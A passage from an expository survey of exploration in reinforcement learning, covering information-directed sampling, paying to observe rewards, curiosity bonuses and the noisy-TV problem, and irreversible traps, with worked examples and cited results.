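where m is the number of samples of the least-sampled action. With m = 100, it is at least 0.015 per round for ever. The proof uses a problem in which the best action has the fewest samples and every other action always pays the same amount. New samples of a constant reward only raise its lower bound. If the pessimist doesn't take the best action in the first round, it never will.

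### Paying for exploration out of safe reward

Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, OTO, switches between the two rules. It sets a benchmark slightly below the best lower bound in the original record. With high probability, each round that uses the pessimist's choice then earns at least a fixed margin above the benchmark. The algorithm adds up the margins from such rounds, past and future, and subtracts the most that exploration could lose. If the total is above zero, it takes the optimist's choice, and otherwise the pessimist's.

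Suppose the best lower bound is 0.5 and the margin is 0.05, so the benchmark is 0.45. The optimist picks an action whose lower bound is 0, so trying it once could lose 0.45 against the benchmark. With ten rounds, the other nine are guaranteed to gain 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, which only equals the possible loss, so the algorithm doesn't explore. With 100 rounds it can make nine trials even if the action's lower bound stays at 0, and with 1,000 rounds it can make 99. If the trials go well, the lower bound rises and each further trial risks a smaller loss.

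This addresses the failure in the opening example while keeping the pessimist's protection. Sentenac and colleagues proved that for any T the algorithm does nearly as well as the better of the two rules. When T is unknown, the algorithm starts with a guess of two rounds and doubles the guess each time those rounds run out. The margin still depends on a number that someone has to choose. Setting that number to zero gives the pure pessimist again, and values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in their experiments.

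### Deep networks that go online

Deep reinforcement learning has the same problem when an agent trained on a fixed record continues to learn by acting. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training continues because the quality of the record limits what offline training can achieve. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common offline method, adds a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions outside the record. *ANCHOR* (2026) examined whether to keep this penalty, and whether to keep using the old data, when online training starts.

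Keeping a strong penalty in place can limit how good the agent eventually becomes. Dropping the old data often caused a sharp fall in performance at the start. The main exception was a door-opening task in which the agent had little success to lose. Cal-QL builds on CQL but calibrates its conservative values to make them better suited to further training.

No single method works everywhere, so *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* treats the choice of method as another setting to tune. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that online training should preserve whichever is stronger at the start, the trained policy or the recorded data, while leaving the agent enough freedom to change. The results matched their predictions in 45 of 63 cases and went the opposite way in three. A designer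 who follows this advice would first compare the policy's performance with that of the behaviour that produced the data, then decide how conservative the agent should remain.

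## How much reward should an agent give up for information?

The designer of an exploration bonus has to choose how much reward the agent will give up for information. If the amount is too small, the agent stops exploring, and if it is too large, the agent keeps measuring things it has no use for, as Klenske and Hennig's bonus controller did. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule that derives the amount from the agent's own beliefs.

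The rule uses two numbers for each action. The expected regret is the reward the agent expects, under its posterior, to lose in the current round by taking that action instead of the best one. The information gain is how much the agent expects the result to reduce its uncertainty about which action is best, measured by the entropy H. H is the sum of −p·log₂ p over all actions, where p is the agent's probability that the action is best. It is 1 bit when two actions are equally likely to be best and no others could be, and 0 when the agent is certain.

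The agent assigns each action a probability so as to minimize the information ratio

Ψ = (expected regret)² / (information gain)

with both quantities averaged over those probabilities. It then draws its action at random. This is information-directed sampling, and Russo and Van Roy proved that it never needs to mix more than two actions.

### One known action and one unknown

In the simplest example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An unknown action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 in the good case and 0.25 in the bad case. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.25 to the good case.

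If the agent knew which case was true, it would earn 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5625 per round on average. The safe action earns 0.5, so its expected regret is 0.0625, and the agent learns nothing from it. The unknown action earns 0.375 on average, so its expected regret is 0.1875. A success would raise the probability of the good case to 0.5, and a failure would lower it to 0.1. The entropy of the agent's belief about which case is true is now 0.811 bits and would average 0.668 bits after the trial, so the expected information gain is about 0.143 bits.

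If the agent takes the unknown action with probability q, the ratio is

(0.0625 + 0.125q)² / 0.143q

The information ratio, which compares regret with information gain, grows without limit as the probability q of trying the unknown action approaches zero, so an agent that minimizes it can't settle on the safe action alone. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) treats the ratio as infinite when regret is positive and information gain is zero. The ratio is lowest at q = 0.5, so the agent tries the unknown action half the time.

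When the safe action gives no information, the best q is the safe action's regret divided by the difference between the two regrets, capped at 1.

| Probability of the good case | Regret of the safe action | Regret of the unknown action | Information gain in bits | Probability of trying the unknown action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.189 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.143 | 0.5 |
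| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.241 | 0.027 | 0.038 |

The information gain cancels out of this formula, so the rule doesn't fix how much reward the agent gives up per bit. In the second row, the agent gives up an extra 0.125 for 0.143 bits, or about 0.87 per bit. In the third row, it gives up about 2.9 per bit, but only in one round out of eight.

The square in the ratio is essential here because an agent that minimized plain regret per bit would take the unknown action in every round, however unlikely the good case had become, and in the bad case it would lose 0.25 per round forever. The random draw matters too. If the agent's belief alone fixed its action, the agent would either never give up the unknown action or reach a belief at which it took the safe action and stay there, because the safe action would teach it nothing.

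The knowledge gradient is an older rule that values a trial by how much a single observation would improve the agent's next decision. It multiplies this improvement by the number of rounds left and adds the action's expected reward. In the example, one success would raise the unknown action's estimated reward to 0.5, the same as the safe action's. No single result could improve the next choice, so the rule gives the trial's information a value of zero. The agent takes the safe action in every round and loses 0.0625 per round on average, however many rounds remain. Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 0.625, but the rule evaluates only one trial at a time.

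### What a trial is worth to later rounds

In dual control, the value of information is how much it reduces later losses. An exact planner can value the unknown action in the same way. When that action has a 0.25 probability of being good, the planner takes the safe action with six or fewer rounds left and tries the unknown one with seven or more. Information-directed sampling tries the unknown action half the time, however many rounds are left. In the last round, when information is no longer useful, it loses 0.125 on average, compared with 0.0625 for the planner. Russo and Van Roy designed the rule for long horizons and left a version that explores less near the end to future work.

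Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, compared the rule with the optimal policy on this same problem, with discounted rewards. They changed the information measure to

(1 − γ)·H + γ·(information gain)

where γ is the discount factor. The first term is the same for every action, so even an uninformative action now has a finite ratio, and the agent can settle on it. They also added a parameter α that moves the rule between minimizing regret alone (α = 1) and minimizing plain regret per unit of information (α near 0). The original rule corresponds to α = 1/2.

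The rule was too greedy on this problem, and α = 0 came closer to the optimum than α = 1/2. With γ = 0.99 and a starting probability of 0.25, the agent with α = 1/2 gives up the unknown action for good once failures outnumber successes by one. With α = 0 it waits until the difference is two, and the optimal planner waits until it is three. The regret with α = 0 still grew only logarithmically with the effective horizon, as the optimal policy's does. But α = 0 isn't always better. Hirling and colleagues found that it explored too much in some problems where both coins were uncertain.

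### A limit on total regret

By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret in a round is the square root of Ψ times the information gain. The gains over all rounds can't add up to more than the entropy H that the agent started with. The total regret is largest if these gains are spread evenly, which gives the bound that Russo and Van Roy proved. Over T rounds, expected regret is at most

√(Ψ̄ · H · T)

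where Ψ̄ is the average information ratio. In the example, the ratio stays below 0.32 at every belief, so expected regret over 1,000 rounds is at most about 16. An agent that always takes the safe action loses 62.5. Over 100,000 rounds, the figures are about 160 and 6,250.

The bound holds for any policy, and information-directed sampling makes the ratio as small as possible in each round. The bound is an average over worlds drawn from the agent's prior, so it gives little assurance about a world that is very unlikely under that prior.

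The largest possible ratio depends on how much each action reveals about the others. For rewards that span a range of at most 1, with information measured in bits, the table gives Russo and Van Roy's limits on this ratio and the resulting guarantees for 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds.

| What a result is informative about | Upper limit on the ratio | Guaranteed regret |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly only the action taken | 0.35 × number of actions | 5,900 |
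| Rewards that are linear in 5 features | 0.35 × 5 | 420 |
| All actions | 0.35 | 190 |

When there are many features but only a few affect the reward, even the linear bound can be weak. *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) also uses a ratio with the regret cubed instead of squared. The upper limit on this ratio is proportional to the number of features that matter and depends on how well the available actions cover all the features. By the same argument as before, the regret bound grows as T^(2/3), faster than √T, so it helps mainly when there are few rounds compared with the number of features.

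### Actions that cannot be the best

Thompson sampling is a popular exploration rule in which the agent draws one model at random from its posterior and takes the action that is best in that model. Like optimism, it rules out any action that the agent knows is not the best, even if that action would reveal the best one.

Russo and Van Roy consider a set of numbered actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2k), where k is the number of the winning action. This reward is at most 0.5, so the extra action is never the best, but trying it once identifies the winner. With 100 numbered actions, Thompson sampling and optimistic algorithms test them one at a time and try 49.5 losing actions on average before finding the winner. Information-directed sampling takes the extra action once and gives up less than 1 in total reward.

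The extra action yields 6.64 bits of information, while a numbered action yields 0.08. A greedy agent would also start with the extra action here, because its average reward is 0.026, compared with 0.01 for each numbered action. But information-directed sampling would choose the extra action even if it revealed the winner without giving any reward, because its ratio would be 0.15, compared with about 12 for a numbered action.

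Some information is useful only in combination. Suppose exactly one of 64 switches works. The agent can test any group of n switches at once, which gives a reward of 1/n if the working switch is among them, or take a safe option that always gives 0.5. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining switches each time, so it finds the working one in six tests and loses about 5 units of reward in total compared with using the working switch from the start. With many rounds left, the knowledge-gradient agent tests single switches, because only success with a single switch could immediately give it a better choice than the safe option. It loses 31.5 units on average.

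Frazier and Powell proposed a modified knowledge gradient, KG*, that considers repeating the same action many times. This can help the agent with one unknown action, but it doesn't help with the switches, where the agent has to combine the results of different tests.

An agent can also pursue information that it doesn't need. Suppose a shop can show a customer any selection from 1,000 products. She picks the one she likes best and rates it 1 if it is her overall favorite, 1/2 if it is her second choice, 1/3 if it is her third, and so on. The shop should show all 1,000, whatever her tastes.

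Now suppose the shop uses a bonus of 0.1 per bit of information about her whole ranking. It shows everything once and learns her favorite. It then withholds the favorite to find out her second choice, withholds both to find out her third, and continues for 70 rounds, giving up about 66 in ratings. Information-directed sampling never does this, because the shop knows the best selection from the start and has no information about it to gain.

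### Results in simulation

These examples were built to expose weaknesses in the other rules. Russo and Van Roy also ran 2,000 simulations of each of three standard problems on which those rules were known to do well. The first two problems each had ten independent actions, and the third had 30 actions described by five features. The table gives average total regret.

| Rule | Rewards of 0 or 1 | Normally distributed rewards | Linear rewards |
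|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes UCB, an optimistic rule | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| KG* | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

The last two entries in the first row use an approximation that replaces the information gain with a variance measuring how much an action's expected reward depends on which action is best. The KG* figure for linear rewards comes from only 500 runs.

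Information-directed sampling had lower average regret than Thompson sampling in all three problems. KG* did about as well or better, but it had the advantage of being given the number of rounds. The simple knowledge gradient was erratic. When rewards were 0 or 1, its regret was less than 0.7 in the best tenth of runs and more than 159 in the worst tenth.

Information-directed sampling also has bad runs that don't show up in the averages. With normally distributed rewards, it lost more than 158 in the worst 5% of runs, while Thompson sampling lost more than 127. It also needs much more computation. Each decision took 11 milliseconds with ten actions, about 400 times as long as with Thompson sampling, and 186 milliseconds with 70 actions.

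### Choosing what to learn over several steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent may have to take several steps before it can learn anything. Suppose a control panel lies five steps off the agent's usual route. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and only the last gives any information, one bit. The first step gives no information, so its ratio is infinite, and an agent that looks only one step ahead won't take it.

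In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) instead divide by the average information gain per step over the next τ steps. With τ = 5, the first step toward the panel has a ratio of 0.1² / (1/5) = 0.05. They also replace one-round regret with the long-run reward an action gives up compared with the best policy.

The agent also needs to know what to learn about. In a complex world, identifying the best policy exactly may take far too many bits. Lu and colleagues therefore let the designer choose a learning target, which is whatever the agent tries to find out, together with a policy to follow once it knows the target. Their regret bound is

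√(bits needed to learn the target × sum of the ratios) + regret of the target policy

Suppose an agent has 10,000 actions whose mean rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Identifying the best one takes 13.3 bits. The agent could instead look for the first action on the list that comes within 0.05 of the best, which takes at most about 5.8 bits. It would then learn faster but might lose up to 0.05 of reward in every later round. A good target therefore depends on how long the agent will act.

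Calculating the information gain over many steps is difficult. Lu and colleagues propose a shortcut called value-IDS, in which the agent acts as if it will immediately observe the long-run value of its action. It divides the squared loss by the information this value would give about the target policy in the current situation. The method was useful in their experiments, but they proved a regret bound only for a simple class of environments.

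*C-IDS* (2026) applies the idea to whole episodes in worlds that the agent observes only partly. Its agent maximizes expected reward plus an exploration bonus, which is the information gain multiplied by τ, now a weight. If τ equals the lowest achievable regret per bit, a policy that maximizes this sum also minimizes the unsquared ratio of regret to information gain. With any other weight, the two objectives can lead to different policies. The designer doesn't know the right τ in advance, because it depends on what the agent currently believes.

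*Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) keeps the original rule for a single choice. The agent again mixes two actions, using a ratio that depends on the current situation. If no action offers any information, it takes the one with the lowest expected regret.

### Paying to see the reward

In all of these examples, the agent sees the results of its actions for free, but often someone has to measure them. A human supervisor who rates an agent's work, for example, may charge for each rating or go home in the evening, but the quality of the work still matters when nobody rates it.

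Suppose the agent in the example with one unknown action must give up 0.1 of reward to see the reward from that action. This raises the regret of a trial from 0.1875 to 0.2875 and leaves the information gain at 0.143 bits. The same formula gives q = 0.0625/0.225, so the agent now tries the action in 28% of rounds instead of 50%.

An optimistic agent does much worse. The unknown action's highest plausible reward is the same whether or not the agent pays to observe it, so the agent takes the action without paying the fee. It never learns the reward and stays optimistic, so in the bad case it loses 0.25 per round forever.

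*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes several test worlds of this kind. In one, the agent is penalized each time it asks to see a reward. In another, a button in the starting cell turns a monitor on or off. The agent loses reward while the monitor is on, and loses more if it collects a coin during that time. The best policy therefore turns the monitor off before collecting the large coin, but an agent that always did this would never find out how much reward the coin gives. In a third world, the agent has to take a sequence of penalized actions before it can see any reward.

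Some rewards may never be visible. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of three doors. The right door leads to a snake and the upper one to gold. The left door leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see which. A bonus that shrinks as the agent observes more rewards would stay large for the left door, so the agent would keep going through it forever.

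Their algorithm assumes the worst about any reward that the agent has never seen, so the agent eventually settles on the gold. Pessimism alone would also keep the agent from rewards that are merely hard to see, so the algorithm alternates with a second process whose only purpose is to observe every reward that the agent can. After enough failed attempts to observe a reward, the agent stops trying and keeps its pessimistic assumption.

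The algorithm from Kazemipour and colleagues separates two reasons a reward may be unknown. The agent may not have looked properly, or the reward may be impossible to observe. They proved an upper bound on how much experience the algorithm needs to approach the best worst-case policy, assuming that the monitor either shows the true reward or hides it. The algorithm also learned faster than an earlier one in more than four dozen benchmarks.

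### When a test can do lasting harm

In Russo and Van Roy's model, actions never change the world, so a bad trial adds one round of regret and leaves the agent with the same choices as before. Suppose that in the problem with 100 numbered actions, the revealing action also has a 10% chance of destroying the equipment, after which no action earns any reward. That action's regret in the current round is still about 0.97 and it still yields 6.64 bits, so its ratio is still 0.14, and the agent takes it whether it has 100 rounds left or 10,000.

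With 100 rounds left, this is a good choice, because the expected damage is about 10 and testing the actions one by one would give up about 50 in reward. With 10,000 rounds left, the expected damage is about 1,000, so the agent should test the actions one by one. A dual controller that planned exactly would make the right choice in both cases, because it would value the test by its effect on all later reward.

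Lu and colleagues' long-run version of regret also includes the damage. With 10,000 rounds left, the revealing action's ratio rises to about 150,000, compared with about 12 for testing a numbered action, so the agent avoids it. But this works only if the agent's model includes the risk. An agent that assigns zero probability to the equipment breaking still calculates a ratio of 0.14.

Information gain can also count information that the agent will never be able to use. Suppose an untried action is equally likely to be the best one or to destroy the equipment. A single trial would show which, so its information gain is one bit either way. But if the equipment breaks, the agent has no later choice in which to use that bit. Hirling and colleagues note that problems in which actions affect the environment call for a different definition of information gain.

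The number of bits also doesn't measure what is at stake. Lu and colleagues cite Howard's 1966 remark that if losing all your money on the stock market is exactly as likely as having whale steak for supper, learning that either has happened gives you the same amount of information.

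## Why do curious agents get stuck on random noise?

Information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best. Many deep reinforcement learning agents use a simpler measure that ignores the task. The agent trains a world model to predict its next observation and gives itself a reward, called an intrinsic reward, whenever the prediction is wrong. The reward from the task is called extrinsic. A model usually predicts badly where it has little data, so rewarding its errors should lead the agent to new places, and the data from those places should reduce the errors.

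*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces two versions of this reward to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. One is the prediction error itself, and the other is how much that error falls when the model trains on the new observation. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) built a controller that seeks out situations where, from experience, it expects to learn something. In tests in an artificial environment with random outcomes, it could outperform earlier systems that used methods such as random search.

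Later researchers often went back to the raw prediction error, because measuring improvement in large networks takes a lot of computation. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), by Deepak Pathak and three co-authors, applied it to agents that see images. An extra network predicts which action the agent took from the images before and after a step. The world model then predicts only the features that this network uses, which should leave out anything the agent can't affect. An agent with no reward except curiosity crossed a large part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

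The plant with an unknown gain b makes the difference from dual control clear. If the controller applies an input u, its average squared prediction error is

s²u² + Q

where s² is the variance of its belief about b and Q is the variance of the noise. The cautious controller counts this same sum as a cost, and a curious controller would count it as a reward. The curious controller would always apply the largest input allowed, because neither the state x nor its target appears in the formula. This is probing with no term for the task. As the controller learns the gain, s² falls toward zero and the reward falls to Q, which is pure noise.

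### A new room against a coin-flip screen

Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and a screen shows 0 or 1 at random each time the agent looks at it. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every look and never shrinks. A new room gives an error of 4 on the first visit, and each visit halves it. The room's error is 0.25 on the fifth visit and 0.125 on the sixth, so from the sixth visit on, the screen gives more reward than the room.

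The agent can earn a total reward of at most 8 from visiting the room, and it can get the same reward from 32 looks at the screen. Matching a hundred such rooms would take 3,200 looks. In a finite world, the agent eventually runs out of errors it can learn to correct, but the screen keeps producing new errors.

### The television experiments

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. An agent using Pathak's action-based features outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers saw no sign of the noise problem in these games, so they built an environment to produce it.

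Burda and colleagues used a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 only for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training. The results are learning curves rather than a single measure of the slowdown, so the experiment shows that the television slows learning more clearly than it shows by how much.

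*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports an agent getting stuck on noise without a television. The study used "sticky" versions of Atari games, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and few rewards, an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, so its error stayed high. It scored 400 on average, while the same learning algorithm without a bonus scored 2,497. In Private Eye, the scores were 33 and 105.

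*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes another natural trap, in the Atari game Bank Heist. The banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves or enters a maze, and the dynamite the car drops explodes at unpredictable times. A curious agent kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite. It covered much less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

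### Noise that is always there and noise the agent makes

A television that is already on produces random images whatever the agent does. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) calls this state noise and distinguishes it from action-triggered noise, which appears only when the agent does something, such as pressing a button on a remote control.

Pathak's action-based features can filter out state noise, such as flickering unrelated to the agent's actions, because this noise doesn't help a network guess which action the agent took. But if the agent has a remote control for a television, a new picture is evidence that it pressed the button. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) acknowledged that these features fail when the agent itself causes the noise. The agent can also carry the source of such noise with it, as in the test used by *Beyond Surprise*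 (2023), where it carries the television and can watch it at any time.

A curious agent can get stuck on something that isn't random if it is hard enough to predict. Pathak and his 2019 co-authors give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys' movements follow from physics, but they are so hard to predict that the robot could play with the same keys indefinitely. The same happens when the agent's network is too small or its observations leave out something important.

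### Predicting a fixed random network

Random network distillation (RND), the method in the second Burda study, rewards the agent for errors in predicting a neural network's output instead of the next observation. This network has random weights that never change, and a second network is trained to reproduce its output for each observation. The second network's error is large for unfamiliar observations because it hasn't trained on anything similar. Randomness in the next observation doesn't matter, since the fixed network always gives the same output for the same image. The coin-flip screen has only two images to learn, so the reward soon disappears.

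In Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored 8,152, compared with 400 for the prediction-error bonus and 4,753 for an average human. In Private Eye it scored 8,666, but in Gravitar, Pitfall! and Solaris it did about as well as an agent with no bonus.

RND works on a screen with two images because they repeat, but a screen that shows a new random picture each time is always unfamiliar. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) makes this point about another bonus: an agent using it would ignore random flipping between a few preset images but could be stuck forever in front of an endless series of new ones. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that RND agents were vulnerable when an action filled the screen with a random photograph. In the portable-television test, most of RND's reward came from watching television. A version of RND that rewards new kinds of surprise watched less, and it was the only curious agent in the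 comparison to beat an agent with no curiosity (0.9 against 0.85).

RND also has two drawbacks unrelated to noise. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), it depends on a suitable choice of the random network, and its reward fades as the trained network learns to generalize. An agent can then lose its incentive to explore while parts of the world are still unexplored.

### Disagreement between several models

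Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta trained five world models on the same experience, with different starting weights and different random samples of the data. The agent's reward is the variance of the models' predictions. On the coin-flip screen, a model that has seen n independent results predicts their average, and the variance between such averages is 0.25/n. The reward therefore falls from 0.025 after ten results to 0.0025 after a hundred, as the models come to agree on the average. The prediction error stays near 0.25 because none of them can predict the next result.

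"Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement" tested a reward based on how much several models' predictions disagree, using images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another image of a 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, but a prediction-error reward stayed higher for the random transition. In a maze with a television, disagreement did better than prediction error, and without the television the two were similar.

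The disagreement method needs several models, and they agree only after enough data. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), which uses disagreement to approximate information gain, also states that disagreement falls to zero given enough samples. Random photographs have far more possible values than a coin flip, so the models may disagree about them for a long time. Even when the models agree, they can share a mistake. In the portable-television test, a disagreement agent was one of the agents that failed to beat the baseline without curiosity.

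### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues used one network with two outputs, the expected next observation and the variance around it. Their reward is

(prediction error)² − η × predicted variance

where η is a weight that the designer chooses. The network learns the variance from its own errors. Training divides each squared error by the predicted variance, which makes a large variance attractive where errors are large, but adds a penalty that grows with the variance. The network therefore does best by predicting high variance only where it can't reduce the error.

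With η = 1 and a correct variance of 0.25, the reward for the coin-flip screen goes to zero. If the network estimates the variance as 0.20, the agent gets a reward of 0.05 per look forever, which is enough to trap it once everything else gives less. If the estimate is too high, the reward is negative, and the agent may avoid things it could learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of noise from ignorance, and that the variance estimates can be unreliable far from the training data, which is where exploration takes the agent.

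In their experiments, the method protected against action-triggered noise. In grid worlds with four and six rooms, one action replaced about half of the next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error visited far fewer states when this action was available, while their agent was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an extra action showed random photographs, their method did better than raw pixel error, RND and Pathak's action-based features. Without the photographs, their method did about as well as raw pixel error, so protecting against noise barely reduced performance, but RND and the action-based features, which don't predict pixels, did better than both. Each result is an average over five runs.

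### Rewarding learning progress

Hou and colleagues returned to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. A second network, the error model, learns how large the world model's error was before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of this expected earlier error minus the logarithm of the current one.

If the world model predicts the average of n results from the coin-flip screen, its expected squared error on the next result is 0.25 + 0.25/n. One more look lowers this error by 0.25/(n(n + 1)), which is about 0.0023 after ten looks. The reward falls quickly because the agent soon has almost nothing left to learn.

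A simpler way to measure progress is to compare the errors on one observation before and after training on it. Bhaskara and Wang use this measure for Schmidhuber's improvement reward, but it can mislead. Suppose the model moves its prediction 10% of the way toward each new result. Its squared error on that result always falls by 19%, so the agent earns about 0.05 per look forever, even though its prediction of the next result gets no better. Hou and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the current error on an observation that the model hasn't yet trained on.

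On the handwritten digits, the reward for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for the noise-subtracting method. Hou and colleagues also tested state noise and action-triggered noise separately in a 3D maze with 2,176 states. With a wall of random pixels in the middle room, the learning-progress agent visited 1,434 states on average. When standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, it visited 1,340. Both averages were the highest in the comparison. Hou and colleagues say that the agent also covered the most states in the noise-free maze, but their averages imply about 1,269, slightly behind the best rival's 1,276.

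They also used a car in a valley and divided the car's position and speed into 100 cells. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive a random observation instead. The table gives the average percentage of cells visited over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT, novelty measured by distance in time | 82.2 | 53.5 |
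| EME, novelty measured by a learned distance | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Action-based features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning progress lost the least when Hou and colleagues added noise, but four other methods beat it without noise. With noise, it led disagreement by six points, but its own results varied by about 15 points between runs, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. Noise subtraction did poorly even without noise. Its inventors had found that one of its settings needs careful tuning in some environments, which may partly explain this.

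An agent rewarded for learning progress gets nothing until its model begins to improve, so it could abandon something that takes a lot of data before the first improvement. *Curiosity-Critic* instead trains a network to estimate the error that will remain after learning has finished, and rewards the agent for the error above this level. For the bunch of keys, the estimate would include whatever this particular model can't learn. In a small grid world with both random and learnable cells, the method gave a more accurate world model than raw error, RND or a bonus for rarely visited cells. The environment was deliberately minimal, so it is still unclear how the method performs with images.

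### Distraction by things that can be learned

Suppose a corridor contains 1,000 panels, each with a fixed picture that the agent learns in one look. The exit is 20 steps away, and reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and each new picture gives an intrinsic reward of 0.01.

If the agent goes straight to the exit, its discounted reward is 0.99²⁰, or 0.818. Looking at a panel first delays the exit by one step, which lowers that value by 0.008 but adds 0.01. The agent therefore looks at all 1,000 panels before it leaves. None of the remedies prevents this, because the pictures aren't noise. The models' predictions for each picture differ until they have been trained on it, the prediction error falls to zero, and the agent makes real progress in learning it.

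The pictures stop distracting the agent once it has seen them all, unlike the coin-flip screen, which never runs out. But the real world has practically endless detail to learn. Lowering the intrinsic reward to 0.005 makes this agent go straight to the exit, but the right value depends on the distance to the exit. If the exit is 200 steps away, the reward for reaching it is worth 0.134 and each step of delay reduces that by only 0.0013, so the agent would stop for the pictures again.

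There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. In the large-scale study, curious agents did worse than random play in some Atari games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues attribute such failures either to exploration having little to do with the score or to the agent exploring inefficiently. In Bank Heist, the noise-subtracting agent escaped the noise and covered more of the maze than the trapped agent, but it scored poorly because what it explored wasn't useful for the game.

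### Why a dual controller isn't distracted

A dual controller values information only for the later costs it can reduce. In the two-step problem with an unknown gain, s² is the only uncertainty that an earlier input can reduce to lower the cost of the last step. Knowing what a panel shows would not change that cost, so the controller gains nothing by looking.

Raising the noise variance Q from 1 to 100 makes the same input a hundred times less informative to the controller, but it would raise a curious agent's reward for pure noise from 1 to 100.

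An exact planner in the corridor would ignore all the panels unless one of them could change what it did. Suppose the exit has two doors, only one of which opens, and a wrong guess adds ten steps. Going straight to the exit and guessing has a value of 0.779. If the planner's model specifies that panel 7 shows which door opens, looking at that panel first raises the value to 0.810. If the model specifies only that one of the 1,000 panels shows the door, searching for that panel has a value of about 0.08, so the planner guesses. To make these comparisons, the planner needs a model of how the panels relate to the doors. In a large world, designers have to approximate this planning, and prediction error is popular because it is easy to compute.

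*BAMDP Shaping* describes curiosity as an estimate of the value of information that goes wrong at the television, where the error stays high but watching adds no value. It suggests paying the agent for changes in prediction error instead of for the error itself. The bonus for each step is then

γ × new error − old error

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the error is 0.25 at the screen and 0.05 elsewhere. The agent gains 0.1975 when it starts watching, loses 0.0025 on each further look and loses 0.2005 when it turns away. It can no longer collect a reward by staying.

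The comparison with dual control assumes that the agent has a task. Without one, information has no value to a dual controller, so it would never probe. Curiosity is useful in that situation because it lets an agent explore before anyone has decided what it should do. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* trains agents this way and then adapts them to particular tasks. Time spent on the panels might then be useful if a later task depended on the pictures.

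## When does seeking information lead an agent into danger?

A curious agent distracted by a television or a corridor full of pictures loses only time. Exploration can do more harm when the agent can't undo its actions. Suppose an agent has to go through one of two identical doors, and neither opens from the inside. Behind one door it earns 1 per step forever, and behind the other it earns 0. If the better door is equally likely to be the left or the right one, the agent chooses wrongly half the time, so its average regret after T steps is T/2 whatever algorithm it uses.

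Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming an ergodic environment, in which the agent could leave the wrong room and try the other door. Leike cites a 2009 bound by Auer and co-authors for such environments, which after t steps is of order

d · S · √(A·t)

up to logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the diameter, the number of steps a policy needs on average to get from one state to any other. If climbing out of a pit takes 1,000 steps and every other trip takes at most 10, the pit makes the bound a hundred times larger. If there is no way out, d is infinite and the bound says nothing.

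Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity is an unusually risky simplification. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse with other kinds of noise, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in others. Agents with sublinear regret in ergodic environments are known to fall into traps when the environment contains them.

### A weaker standard

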